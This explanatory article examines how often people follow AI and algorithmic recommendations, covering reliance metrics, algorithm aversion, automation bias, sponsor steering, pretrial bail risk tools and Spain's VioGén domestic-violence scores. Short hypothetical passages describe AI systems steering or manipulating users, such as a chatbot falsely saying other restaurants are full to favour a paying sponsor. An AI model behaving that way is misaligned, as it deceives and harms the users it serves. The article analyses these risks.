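# How persuasive AI recommendations are: when people act on them, when that helps, and when it lets others steer them

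## What makes advice persuasive, and when persuasiveness helps

AI recommendations include a chatbot's suggestion of where to have dinner, the risk scores judges receive, the diagnoses suggested to doctors, and the row of products shoppers see under the one they came for. People can, at least formally, ignore all of these, so the good or harm the recommendations do depends on how good the advice is for the person who gets it and how often people act on it.

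Suppose 100 people ask the dinner question and 40 of them eat at the restaurant the chatbot recommends. The *adoption rate*, the share of recommendations that people act on, is 40%. If 25 of the 100 would have eaten there anyway, the recommendation raised the chance of a visit by 15 percentage points, which is its *persuasive effect*. The *deployer* is the company that provides the chatbot to these people and sets its goal.

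Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, imagined a companion chatbot that, when asked about dinner, recommends a restaurant that pays for the mention. The restaurant is a *sponsor*, an outside party that pays for the system to favour its product or view. The chatbot's answer is an example of *steering*, which means shaping recommendations to serve the deployer or a sponsor instead of the user. A deployer can steer with a *nudge*, a change in how options appear that shifts choices without removing any options, such as putting the sponsor's restaurant at the top of the list. It can also steer through *manipulation*, which is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement instead of giving them reasons they can check. The chatbot would be manipulating the user if it falsely said that everywhere else nearby was full. Steering doesn't always involve manipulation,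 since a labelled advertisement that makes true claims still steers. Manipulation can also happen without serving a sponsor. For example, a diet app could use invented statistics to frighten its users into eating vegetables.

### What people would have done anyway

How often people follow recommendations can differ greatly from how often the recommendations change what they do. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (Sharma, Hofman and Watts, 2015) gives the example of someone who visits Amazon for winter gloves, notices a hat among the recommended products and clicks on it. Counting every such click as the recommender's effect could overstate that effect, because someone buying gloves in winter might well have searched for a hat next anyway.

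To find out how many clicks product recommendations caused, researchers examined nine months of browsing by 2.1 million people who had agreed to share their history. They looked for products whose page visits suddenly rose while direct interest in the product recommended on the same page stayed flat. Suppose visits to a page for gloves surge, and the page recommends a hat that no more people than usual are looking for. Any extra clicks from the gloves to the hat were then caused by the recommendation, and dividing them by the number of extra visitors gives the rate at which recommendations cause clicks. More than 4,000 products met the condition. At least 75% of the recommendation clicks on these products would probably have happened anyway.

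The logs recorded page views, not purchases, and the figure comes from one shop at one time. But it fits with an earlier randomised trial that Sharma and colleagues cite. A Latin American shopping site switched recommendations on or off for 600,000 users, and those who had them viewed 5–9% more pages. When measured by clicks, recommenders usually appear to account for 10–30% of a site's activity.

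### How researchers measure adoption

Few laboratory studies can observe what a participant would have done without the advice, so researchers use indirect measures. The crudest is the agreement fraction, which *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) defines as the proportion of final answers that match the AI's. A high agreement fraction doesn't show that the advice influenced anyone, because a person and an AI who are both usually right will usually agree anyway.

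The switch fraction comes closer to measuring persuasion. Participants answer, see the advice and answer again, and the researcher counts how often they change their answer to match it. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, point to a version that includes only cases where the person initially disagreed with the system, while other definitions include all decisions. If person and system disagree in a third of cases, a switch fraction of 30% under the first definition is 10% under the second.

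For numerical estimates there is the weight of advice, the distance a person moves towards the advice divided by the distance there was to move:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

The weight someone gives to advice can be measured by how far they move from their own estimate toward the recommended one. Someone who guesses that a repair will cost $200, hears $300 from the system and settles on $225 has moved a quarter of the way, so the weight is 0.25. Ignoring the advice would give a weight of 0, and adopting it outright a weight of 1. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) recommends this measure for answers that are not a choice between fixed options. The approach is older than AI advice, and *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces much of this work to the judge-advisor framework, which psychologists used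 to study how one person uses another's opinion.

High scores on these scales are neither good nor bad in themselves. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out that agreement and switching don't show whether the advice was correct. The goal is *appropriate reliance*, which means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Measuring this takes two rates, one for right advice and one for wrong advice, and it is important to keep them separate.

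### A thousand cases

Let H be the share of cases that a person gets right alone, and A the share that the system gets right. Suppose the person follows blindly at rate p, meaning that the decision to follow has nothing to do with whether the advice is correct. Then a share p of the answers is as good as the system's and the rest are as good as the person's own:

quality = pA + (1 − p)H = H + p(A − H)

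Every increase in p helps if the system is a better judge than the person, and hurts if the person is the better judge. Someone who follows advice blindly can never do better than the more accurate of the two.

Suppose a person and an AI system each answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Both are right on 600, only the person is right on 100, only the system is right on 200, and both are wrong on 100. The person's accuracy (H) is therefore 70%, and the system's (A) is 80%. Whether the person follows the system matters only on the 300 questions where they disagree.

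| How the person treats the advice | Right where both were right | Right where only the person was right | Right where only the system was right | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never follows | 600 | 100 | 0 | 700 |
| Always follows | 600 | 0 | 200 | 800 |
| Follows blindly half the time | 600 | 50 | 100 | 750 |
| Follows 90% of advice that would correct an error and 30% of advice that would cause one | 600 | 70 | 180 | 850 |
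| Follows 30% of advice that would correct an error and 90% of advice that would cause one | 600 | 10 | 60 | 670 |

The person who gets 850 right beats both the system and their own unaided judgement, which no blind follower can do. The person who gets 670 right would have done better without the system, even though it is more accurate than they are. That person and the one who follows blindly half the time both switch in 150 of the 300 disagreements, and both end up agreeing with the system in 850 of the 1,000 cases. They therefore score the same on both of the usual measures, although the one who follows blindly half the time gets 80 more answers right. The person who never follows the system still agrees with it 70% of the time.

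If a person follows a share r of the error-correcting advice and a share w of the error-causing advice, the total is 700 + 200r − 100w. The advice helps on balance as long as r is more than half of w, which isn't demanding when the system corrects two errors for each one it would cause. Doing better than the system alone is harder. A person who follows 30% of the error-causing advice has to follow more than 65% of the error-correcting advice, or they would do at least as well by letting the system decide.

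Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, give the general version for the case where person and system err independently:

quality = HA + H(1 − A)(1 − w) + (1 − H)Ar

The terms cover the cases where both the person and the AI are right, where only the person is right and rejects the AI's advice, and where only the AI is right and the person follows its advice. In the worked example, their errors overlap more than they would by chance (both are wrong in 100 cases, compared with 60 if their errors were independent), so each has fewer chances to correct the other.

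They also estimated the two rates from more than 41,000 real decisions by 1,229 people in ten datasets, on matters that included skin cancer, faked videos and the risk of rearrest. The AI was right 77% of the time. When it contradicted a person who was wrong, the person adopted its answer in 34% of cases (r). When it contradicted a person who was right, the person adopted its answer in 20% (w). Applied to the 1,000 cases, these rates give 748 right answers, about as many as half-blind following and 52 fewer than always following. People could tell good advice from bad to some degree, but they mostly kept their original answers.

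Part of this stubbornness may come from having answered first. Berger and colleagues compared the advised people with a second person who judged the same disputed case without seeing the AI's answer. When the AI was right, the second person agreed with it 71% of the time, about twice as often as the advised people did. The second person did worse when the AI was wrong, disagreeing with it in only 47% of cases. But because the AI was usually right, letting a second person settle disagreements was on average 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving the first person the advice.

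Whether people should follow more of an AI's advice, or follow it more selectively, depends on how accurate the AI is compared with them. In one dataset, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time, and the AI was right 87% of the time. They would have done better by accepting more advice, even if they got no better at telling when it was wrong. When people classified book reviews as positive or negative, they were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%, so they could have improved much only by getting better at telling good advice from bad.

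### Algorithm aversion and automation bias

Psychologists have names for both ways people fail to rely on advice appropriately. *Algorithm aversion* means rejecting a system's advice even though it is better than one's own judgement, which corresponds to a low r. *Automation bias* means following a system's advice when it is wrong and the person could have known that, which corresponds to a high w.

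In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked 361 people in a university laboratory to act as admissions officers and forecast how well real business students had done. Some participants first went through 15 practice cases with feedback on their own forecasts, a statistical model's, or both, while a control group skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for ten more students. Choosing the model would have earned them $1.78 on average, against $1.38 for their own forecasts, but people who had seen the model's results chose it less often than those who had not.

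This held in all four studies that varied what people saw beforehand, including two about airline passengers in which the model made about half as much error as people did. Across the five studies, 83% of those who had watched both forecasters had seen the model do better, yet they were still among the least likely to choose it. The evidence for that subgroup is a little weaker, because the difference could have been due to chance in one of the airline studies, though a larger repetition found it again. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that people forgive human mistakes more readily than a model's. For example, a driver whose own shortcut ends in traffic shrugs it off, but loses faith in a satnav that makes the same mistake. Seeing the model err lowered confidence in it every time, while seeing a person err lowered confidence in the person in only one study of four.

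In an early experiment on automation bias, 80 students used a simple flight simulator, half of them with an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do (Skitka, *Automation*, a report to NASA). Linda Skitka ran the experiment with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (Aviation Today, *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer*, 2000). The students knew that the aid was occasionally wrong and that the gauges and map on the same screen were always right. The aid gave six instructions that those instruments contradicted, and students obeyed an average of 3.92 of them. Only one student obeyed none, and 23% obeyed all six. The aid also did not announce six events that needed a response. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, compared with 0.18 for students without it.

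Over all 100 events, the students who had the aid responded correctly to 88.67 and the others to 83.68. Skitka notes that the aided students were almost exactly as reliable as the aid itself, which is what the formula gives for someone who always follows it. Automation bias made them miss cases they could easily have caught, but they still did better overall because A was greater than H.

People rely too little on a model in some experiments and too much on an alarm in others. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) observe that research on algorithm aversion has mostly used forecasts of human behaviour, where even the best model errs often and visibly. Research on automation bias has mostly used diagnosis and monitoring, where people could check the correct answer but don't. These differences between tasks seem a better guide to how people will treat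 advice than any general claim that they trust machines too much or too little.

Staff at the child-welfare hotline of Allegheny County use a risk score from 1 to 20 to help decide which calls to investigate. A technical fault fed some wrong inputs into the model, so staff sometimes saw a miscalculated score. They followed the recommendation less often in those cases, even where an *override*, a decision by a professional that departs from the system's recommendation, needed a supervisor's approval. Many of the errors were small, which limits the evidence, but it does show people following recommendations selectively in real work. Besides the score, staff had heard the call and could open the family's records.

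In the lie-detection experiment of *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), participants who knew nothing about their AI adviser's quality followed good and poor advisers at similar rates. They switched to the adviser's answer in 22% of disagreements when it was poor, 24% when it was middling and 25% when it was good, and these differences were not statistically significant. Telling participants the adviser's quality made them follow the poor adviser less, but did not make them follow the good one more.

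### What raises or lowers adoption

Several recent experiments changed how often people adopted advice without changing its quality, so a persuasive system is not necessarily a good one.

How expert people feel affects whether they accept advice. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had participants make a series of personal-finance decisions with an AI whose advice was always appropriate, and never told them who had been right. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable accepted less of the advice as the series went on. The AI made no errors that could explain this decline, which the researchers attribute to the effort of reconciling each recommendation with one's own view. The decline was smaller when the AI gave no advice on some randomly chosen decisions, but participants who felt inexpert tended to accept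 less of the advice from an AI that sometimes abstained.

Tailoring may also make advice more persuasive, but the results conflict. Rahman and colleagues asked 240 people with investing experience to rank three drug companies as long-term investments, discuss the ranking with an AI and rank them again. The researchers chose in advance which order the AI would defend, rotating through all six possible orders, so its view carried no information about which company was best. When the AI drew only on company data and the participant's stated reasons, 35.0% changed their ranking. When it also tied each argument to the participant's age, job, income or values, 59.2% did, and they moved further towards the AI's order. Matching the AI's tone to the participant's personality had no reliable effect. People who got the tailored arguments reported feeling more influenced than the others did, but rated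 the AI no more correct, intelligent or trustworthy.

*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) found that a plain AI assistant lowered people's confidence in experts more than a warm or personalized one did. The 407 participants read about a fictional flood barrier, decided whether to approve a risk budget that experts recommended, and then talked to an assistant that presented arguments against the experts. Confidence in the experts fell about seven points less, on a 100-point scale, when the assistant was warm or when it explained the arguments through the participant's own field and hobbies. When it did both, confidence fell roughly as much as with the plain assistant. These changes made no detectable difference to participants' decisions. In every version, 54–60% of those who had first approved the budget later rejected it, while only 9.5% of those who had first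 rejected it later approved it.

The two experiments may conflict less than they seem to. Tailoring may persuade when it addresses what is at stake for the reader and do little when it is only decoration. An investor who hears what a volatile share could mean for someone of their age and income learns something relevant to the choice. A kitchen analogy teaches a caterer nothing about a flood budget, and Yazan and colleagues suggest that such padding dilutes an argument. Nobody has tested the two kinds of tailoring against each other, so this explanation is a guess. Neither experiment had a group that reconsidered without AI, so the results show only how tailoring or tone changed the conversation's persuasive effect, not how large the full effect was.

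The rankings were rotated, and the tailored AI would have moved people just as readily towards any of the six orders. That makes it harder to say that its persuasiveness helped them.

### When someone steers the advice

An honest system's mistakes fall where its weaknesses happen to lie. A steered system's bad advice falls where somebody profits from it. Suppose that a share s of recommendations is steered and the rest are honest. Each honest recommendation that the user follows brings a gain g over what they would have chosen alone, and each steered one costs them d. If the user follows both at the same rate p, the average change per recommendation is

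p[(1 − s)g − sd]

The user breaks even when s = g/(g + d). With a gain of 10 and a loss of 20, the break-even share is 10/30, or one third. The adviser leaves the user better off if s is below this share and worse off if it is above.

The adoption rate p multiplies the whole bracket, so it changes the size of the result but not its sign. If a fifth of recommendations are steered, the bracket is 8 − 4 = 4, and raising p from 40% to 80% doubles the user's gain from 1.6 to 3.2. If half are steered, the bracket is 5 − 10 = −5, and the same increase in p doubles the user's loss from 2 to 4. In both cases, a deployer that earns a fee m for each steered choice also doubles its income per recommendation, psm, so it has a reason to make its system more persuasive whether or not that helps the user. It can do this by improving the advice, but there are other ways.

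Break-even is also a lenient standard. When exactly one third of the recommendations a user follows are steered, the user is no better off than with no adviser, because the losses from steered advice cancel the gains from honest advice. Each steered recommendation that replaces an honest one leaves the person who follows it 30 worse off, counting the 20 lost and the 10 forgone.

If users follow steered advice less often than honest advice, an adviser can steer more of its recommendations and still be worth having. Let p now be the rate at which users follow honest recommendations, and q the rate for steered ones. The user's average change becomes (1 − s)pg − sqd, and the break-even share of steered recommendations becomes pg/(pg + qd). If people follow steered advice half as often, the break-even share rises from a third to a half. Persuasiveness is no longer a single quantity, because a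 higher p helps the user and a higher q hurts them. The deployer's fee depends on q, so the deployer earns more by making steered advice hard to tell from honest advice, and even by giving good honest advice if that makes people less guarded about the rest. The lie-detection result gives some reason to expect q to be close to p when nothing marks the difference, since participants without information about their adviser followed good and poor advice alike.

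### Where persuasion ends and manipulation begins

The steering formula includes gains and losses but not how the system brought about the choice. Many people would object to a false claim that the other restaurants are full, even if the meal turned out well. Exactly what they are objecting to is disputed. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) sorts the definitions of manipulation in the literature by four criteria: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

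A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its reward in training. For instance, a recommender trained to maximise viewing time may earn more reward by making its viewers more predictable. An incentive is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation, because a system could in principle behave manipulatively by accident, and one with an incentive may never act on it. Incentives matter more for prevention, because designers can change what they reward.

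Intent is the natural test of whether a person is manipulating someone, and some philosophers require it, though others think recklessness about one's methods is enough. It is harder to say what intent would mean for software. Carroll and colleagues propose that a system has intent when it can be understood as planning around how its behaviour affects some objective, but they concede that there is no agreed way to establish this. Burtell and Woodside leave intent out of their definition of AI persuasion. Their example is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who became convinced in 2022 that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient, though Google had no wish to convince him of this.

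Manipulation differs from persuasion mainly in its covertness, the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them, since people cannot resist or consent to an influence they do not notice. Covertness is hard to measure because asking people whether a system influenced them encourages them to say yes, and few users understand a recommender well enough to answer.

Nudges complicate the idea that influence is objectionable only when it causes harm. Making organ donation the default greatly increases the number of registered donors because people tend to leave defaults alone. This involves no lying and may well have a good outcome, but it works through inertia rather than reasons. People who require harm will call the nudge benign, unless they consider bypassing deliberation a harm in itself.

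Under the definition of manipulation as deception or bypassed judgement, what matters is whether the influence is covert, and harm is counted separately when weighing gains and losses. Some cases are still hard to classify. In the investment experiment, the company figures were real, the participants noticed the tailoring, and many knew that it had influenced them. On those counts, the AI persuaded them. But it presented a ranking as its own judgement when the researchers had assigned that ranking beforehand, and the participants learned this only after they had chosen.

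## Judges and police who receive risk scores

A risk score gives a judge or police officer advice about someone else. Following bad advice harms a person who is jailed needlessly, or the victim of an attack that the police could have prevented. No sponsor pays for the score, and the deployer is a court or a ministry. Officials differ widely in how often they follow such scores. Bail judges in one large American city override their tool in 18% of all cases, and in more than half of the cases where it recommends detention. Spanish police officers reportedly keep the score that a system gives to victims of domestic violence 95% of the time. Neither rate shows whether the officials are right, because following the score more often helps only if the system judges better than they do, and that is hard to find out in both places.

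### What a bail tool computes

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the accused person waits for trial at home or in jail. The judge can release the person on a promise to return, add conditions such as regular check-ins, demand money bail, or order detention. Pretrial risk tools estimate how likely the person is to miss a court date or be arrested again before the case ends. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) note in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judges, that the tools in use mostly rely on classical statistics and few use machine learning.

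Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a typical pretrial risk tool in a large mid-Atlantic city. The tool adds up points for factors such as age at first arrest, earlier convictions and pending charges. It produces one total from 0 to 73 for the risk of missing court and another from 0 to 30 for the risk of a new arrest, and the judge sees each as a score from 1 to 6. A fixed table turns the two scores into a recommendation. The table recommends release without conditions for about 25% of defendants, release with check-ins by phone or in person for 59%, and detention for 16%. Only the top score for new arrests leads to a recommendation to detain.

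The score predicts risk, but the cut-off for detention is a policy choice that depends on how much risk the deployer will accept to keep people out of jail. Two counties could therefore give the same person the same score and make opposite recommendations.

These tools are far from perfect predictors. One common measure is the chance that a tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who later misbehaved than to one who didn't. Guessing would achieve 0.5 and a perfect tool 1. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools that found values between 0.64 and 0.73, so a judge who knows something the tool doesn't may be able to improve on its prediction.

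### Judges against the score

Judges and risk tools are hard to compare as predictors because a detained person has no chance to miss court or commit a crime outside. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and the tool would have released a different 80, including ten whom the judge sent to jail. We can count how many of the judge's 80 misbehaved, but not how many of the tool's 80 would have, because nobody knows how those ten would have behaved. Released people with the same scores are poor stand-ins, since the judge may have had a good reason to detain these ten that the score left out.

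Judges also differ in how lenient they are. A judge who releases nearly everyone may see more misconduct than a strict colleague without being any worse at predicting it. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the tool at that judge's own release rate. For example, they compared a judge who releases 80% of defendants with a rule that releases the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

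To estimate how that 80% would behave, the researchers used the judges' rota. About 60 judges took turns in a court that never closed, so which judge a defendant got was close to random among people arrested at the same time and place, and the judges' caseloads were similar on average. If one judge released everybody below a certain score, the misconduct rate among those people would be the true rate for all defendants below that score. Where no judge released everybody, the researchers plotted each judge's misconduct rate against their release rate, drew a line through the points and read off its value at 100% release. They repeated this at a range of score cut-offs. For all defendants, the estimated misconduct rate if everyone were released was 14.7%.

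The data covered 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. Judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain, but the tool still influenced them. Release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the threshold where the recommendation switched from release to detention. Defendants on either side of that threshold were much alike, so the drop is a fair estimate of the tool's persuasive effect.

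On average, the misconduct rate among people the judges released was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been if the tool had chosen the same number of people to release. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the tool. About 69% did worse than random release would have, but that estimate is very uncertain, with a margin of error from roughly 40% to 97%. Overall, judges still did worse than the tool when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only new arrests for violent crimes, so the judges were probably not just guarding against the most serious crimes.

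Angelova and colleagues conclude that the city could release every defendant and have a lower misconduct rate, but the number of offences would be higher. Among the people judges released, 15.9% misbehaved, compared with an estimated 14.7% if everyone were released. The judges released only 83% of defendants, so their decisions led to about 13 cases of misconduct per 100 people arrested, compared with nearly 15 if everyone had been released. Whether having 17 fewer people in jail is worth one or two more cases is a question of values that better predictions can't settle.

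### What the better judges know

The remaining 10% of judges beat the tool. Strong and weak judges overrode it equally often and at similar risk scores. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges. No other trait, including experience, sex, race, party and a law degree, made a detectable difference.

The difference seems to come from how judges used information that the tool left out. Judges in this city usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which rarely lasted five minutes. Besides the scores, the report gave the details of the charge, the defendant's address and phone number, and any warning from the pretrial officer. Weaker judges were more likely to detain people who had no phone or lived out of state, though neither predicted misconduct very well. They were also more likely to release people with an officer's warning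 or a charge of violence against an adult, which did predict misconduct.

Weaker judges also became stricter after hearing the case of a defendant who had been out on release and now faced a charge of homicide or another serious violent crime. Over the next four shifts, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the better judges' rate hardly changed. In a survey, the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race when setting money bail, and the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford.

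As Angelova and colleagues stress, all this evidence about mechanisms is suggestive. Their estimates for individual judges are too noisy to identify the 10% with confidence, so a court could not easily let its best judges override the algorithm and require the rest to follow it. But judges' performance in the first half of the data predicted their performance in the second, so the differences are not just luck.

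Some overrides rest on facts that aren't in court databases. Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, studied misdemeanour bail hearings in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. Simple decision rules could reproduce most of what each of 21 magistrates did, but between 2% and 33% of a magistrate's decisions didn't fit any good rule. The researchers read the records for a sample of these decisions, and each was explained by an error in the data, a charge from outside the county, or a detail of the case that the database didn't include.

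The same study gives a reason to give all judges a common recommendation, even if it predicts no better than the average judge: a defendant's freedom depended heavily on which magistrate heard the case. When the researchers matched similar cases, a magistrate ruled the same way as in their own earlier cases 76% of the time, but two different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time.

### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

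Angelova and colleagues had to reconstruct what would have happened without the judges' overrides. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers could test a tool's effect directly because the court agreed to show it to the judge in only some cases. The tool, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), combines nine facts about age and criminal history into separate risk scores for missing court, any new crime and new violent crime. A separate formula uses these three scores to recommend either cash bail or a signature bond, a written promise to return to court.

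In the experiment described in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), a clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived. The judge received a printout with the tool's scores and recommendation only for even-numbered cases. In every case, the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the defendant's job, family and ties to the area.

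In the interim data, the judge gave a signature bond to 74.8% of the 943 people in the group without the PSA and 74.4% of the 948 in the group with it. New crimes were about equally common in both groups. There was little overall effect, but there were hints that the PSA made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men with high scores.

The follow-up asked whether the judge's decisions had become more accurate. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, count two kinds of error. The judge can demand cash bail from someone who would have committed no crime on a signature bond, or give a signature bond to someone who then commits one. Only the second error is visible, but random assignment gives a way round this. The share of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond must be about the same in both groups, and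 each of those people either got a signature bond or faced unnecessary bail:

would stay out of trouble = rightly given a signature bond + unnecessarily given cash bail

If the share of people who get a signature bond and commit no new crime rises when the judge sees the PSA, the share given unnecessary bail must fall by the same amount. In Imai and colleagues' published counts, 52.4% of people without the PSA got a signature bond and committed no new crime, compared with 53.1% of those with it, so unnecessary bail fell by about 0.7 percentage points. Signature bonds followed by a new crime fell from 22.4% to 21.3%. Both changes could easily be due to chance in groups of this size, and Ben-Michael and colleagues, using slightly updated data, found no significant improvement on any measure of error.

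The judge went against the PSA's recommendation in slightly more than 30% of cases. Seeing the recommendation raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points, so the judge would have made most of the matching decisions anyway. Because the PSA changed so few decisions, it couldn't have improved many, even if its recommendations were good.

The trial had no group in which the PSA decided alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues worked out the best and worst results that the data allowed. Even with this uncertainty, letting the PSA decide would have led to substantially more unnecessary cash bail than the judge imposed, with no clear advantage in catching people who went on to commit crimes. The judge's decisions were better if an unnecessary cash bail is considered at least 1.78 times as bad as a missed new crime. Below that ratio the data don't show which is better, and the PSA was not clearly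 better at any ratio the researchers tried. Llama 3, an older language model that the researchers gave the same facts, was also harsher than the judge.

### Would more adoption help?

The two lines of work disagree. Angelova and colleagues' results suggest that most judges in the city they studied should follow the tool more often. Ben-Michael and colleagues' results imply that judges in Dane County should mostly ignore the PSA unless a defendant has high scores and a flag for violence, because following it more often would mean more people facing bail for no good reason. Even in those cases, following it would reduce the error rate by only about 0.4 percentage points on the most cautious assumptions.

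The studies may disagree partly because they asked different questions. Angelova and colleagues matched the tool to each judge's own release rate, so they tested only whether it ranks defendants in the right order. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the PSA's actual recommendations, including the cut-off. A tool could rank defendants better than a judge does and still recommend bail for too many of them. If that is true in Dane County, a more lenient cut-off would fix it, and more adoption might then help there too.

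This can't be the full explanation, because the places, tools and decisions also differ. Cash bail differs from detention because some people pay it and go home. The Wisconsin judge also heard from lawyers, while the judges in the mid-Atlantic city mostly worked from a sheet of paper, and someone with less information has more to gain from a score. The methods carry different risks too. The city study depends on extrapolating to a point that few judges reach. The Wisconsin results don't require that extrapolation, but they come from interim data on around 40% of the people in the trial.

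Dyevre and Shahvaroughi compare both studies and say that comparisons between judges and algorithms have had mixed results. They conclude that risk tools have so far had at most modest effects on real decisions, and they see no sign that judges rely on them too much. Their review also covers an influential simulation for New York, in which a machine-learning model could have cut misconduct by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without more misconduct. Those gains assume that the model makes the decisions, so courts would get only part of them if judges overrode it as often as they override existing tools.

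### Who takes the blame

A recommendation can also change what a judge does without giving the judge new information. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) documents this in Kentucky. Judges there already had a risk level for each defendant before June 2011, when a new policy added a recommendation against money bail for people at low or moderate risk. The calculation of risk stayed the same, so the recommendation should have made no difference if judges used such tools only as a source of information.

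Decisions without money bail rose by about 50% among low- and moderate-risk defendants, for whom the policy recommended them, relative to high-risk defendants, for whom it did not. The policy also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had been ignoring, and this may explain part of the rise. Albright estimates that judges had already been using the risk level in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the rest, the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in cases near the cut-off. Lenient decisions rose by about 15 percentage points even for people facing minor charges with no risk factors, whose risk level was unlikely to surprise judges.

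Albright's explanation is that the recommendation spreads the blame. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the judge can point to the official advice. A little arithmetic shows how much this could matter. Say that jailing a person who would have behaved costs the judge j, and releasing a person who reoffends costs the judge c. The judge should then release anyone whose risk is no higher than

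j / (j + c)

With j = 1 and c = 3, the judge releases people with a risk of up to 25%. If a recommendation to release removes a third of the blame, c falls to 2 and the limit rises to 33%, even though the judge's view of the defendant hasn't changed.

*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models a decision-maker for whom a mistake is worse if it goes against advice. Suppose a judge considers a wrongful release three times as bad as a needless detention, and so releases people with a risk of up to 25%. If ignoring a recommendation to detain makes a wrongful release five times as bad, the judge will release only people with a risk of up to 17%. People between 17% and 25% will go to jail even when the judge has private information that favors release. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that tools should sometimes give no recommendation when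 their predictions are uncertain, so that the judge can use that information freely.

The Kentucky results fit the theory and count against the idea that recommendations work only by informing judges. But Albright did not observe blame, and other explanations remain possible. For example, a judge might take the official recommendation as an instruction. Evidence from elections gives the theory some further support. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then went back to normal afterwards. Misconduct barely changed, so following the recommendations more often seems to have protected the judges more than the public.

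Blame may also help explain why recommendations influenced judges so much in Kentucky and so little in Wisconsin. The public hears about a released defendant who commits a crime, but nobody can identify a jailed defendant who would have stayed out of trouble. A judge who wants to be lenient can therefore use an official recommendation to deflect blame, and Kentucky's new recommendations made that possible. In Wisconsin, when the PSA and the judge disagreed, the PSA was usually harsher, so it offered little such protection.

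### VioGén and the women it scored as low risk

In Spain, police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who reports domestic violence will be attacked again. An officer asks her a set of questions and enters her answers. The system adds up the answers using preset weights and assigns a risk level, which determines what protection she gets. In Málaga, where a police unit handles about ten reports a day, nine or ten women a month reach the "extreme" level and get round-the-clock protection, according to NDTV's *Spanish Police Algorithm Said Woman Was At Medium Risk*.

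The claim that officers keep the system's score in 95% of cases comes from Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*. Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, offered the Spanish interior ministry a free internal audit from 2018 on. When the offer didn't lead to one, Eticas audited the system from outside by reverse engineering it. The Markup's *Police Are Looking to Algorithms to Predict Domestic Violence* (2022) reported the figure and warned that the audit relied on limited data. The 95% is the best available estimate, but it is several years old and doesn't come from a full set of police records.

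The 95% agreement rate is also less comparable with the bail figures than it looks. Eticas and The Markup both describe officers as having the power to raise the score. If officers can't lower it, an officer who finds a score too high must keep it, and the case still counts as agreement. The officers' own reading of the situation also probably shapes the answers they enter. In some of the 95% of cases, the officer would have reached the same level alone, just as the Wisconsin judge often matched a recommendation without needing it. No one has published what officers would decide without the score, so its persuasive effect is unknown.

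There are still reasons to think it is large. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* reports that few officers have training in gender-based violence and that some rely on the result blindly. The score can also influence judges. The journalist Michele Catanzaro describes a mother who reported threats from her husband in 2018 and received a low score. A judge then refused to bar him from visiting their children, partly because of that score. According to Eticas, only 35% of the women knew their score, which makes it hard for the rest to object.

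Some of the women with low scores were later killed. In Madrid in 2022, VioGén rated Lobna Hemid's risk as low, the police accepted the rating, and she went home without further protection. Her husband killed her seven weeks later (The Star, *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her*, 2024). The AI Incident Database's *Incident 747* reports that 247 women have been killed since 2007 after a VioGén assessment. In a sample of 98 women killed between 2010 and 2022, the system had rated 55 at negligible or low risk, according to the Berkeley Journal of Criminal Law.

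### What the deaths can show

Of the 98 women killed, 55 (56%) had negligible or low scores. Whether that reflects badly on the system depends on how common those scores were among all the women assessed. If 56% of all cases were negligible or low, a woman with a low score was as likely to be killed as one with a higher score, and the system was useless for predicting murder. If the share was 75%, women with higher scores were about 2.3 times as likely to be killed, and if it was 90%, seven times as likely. Eticas found that the lowest level alone made up 45% of cases, so the combined share must be higher, but without knowing how much higher, we can't tell how well the scores predicted murder.

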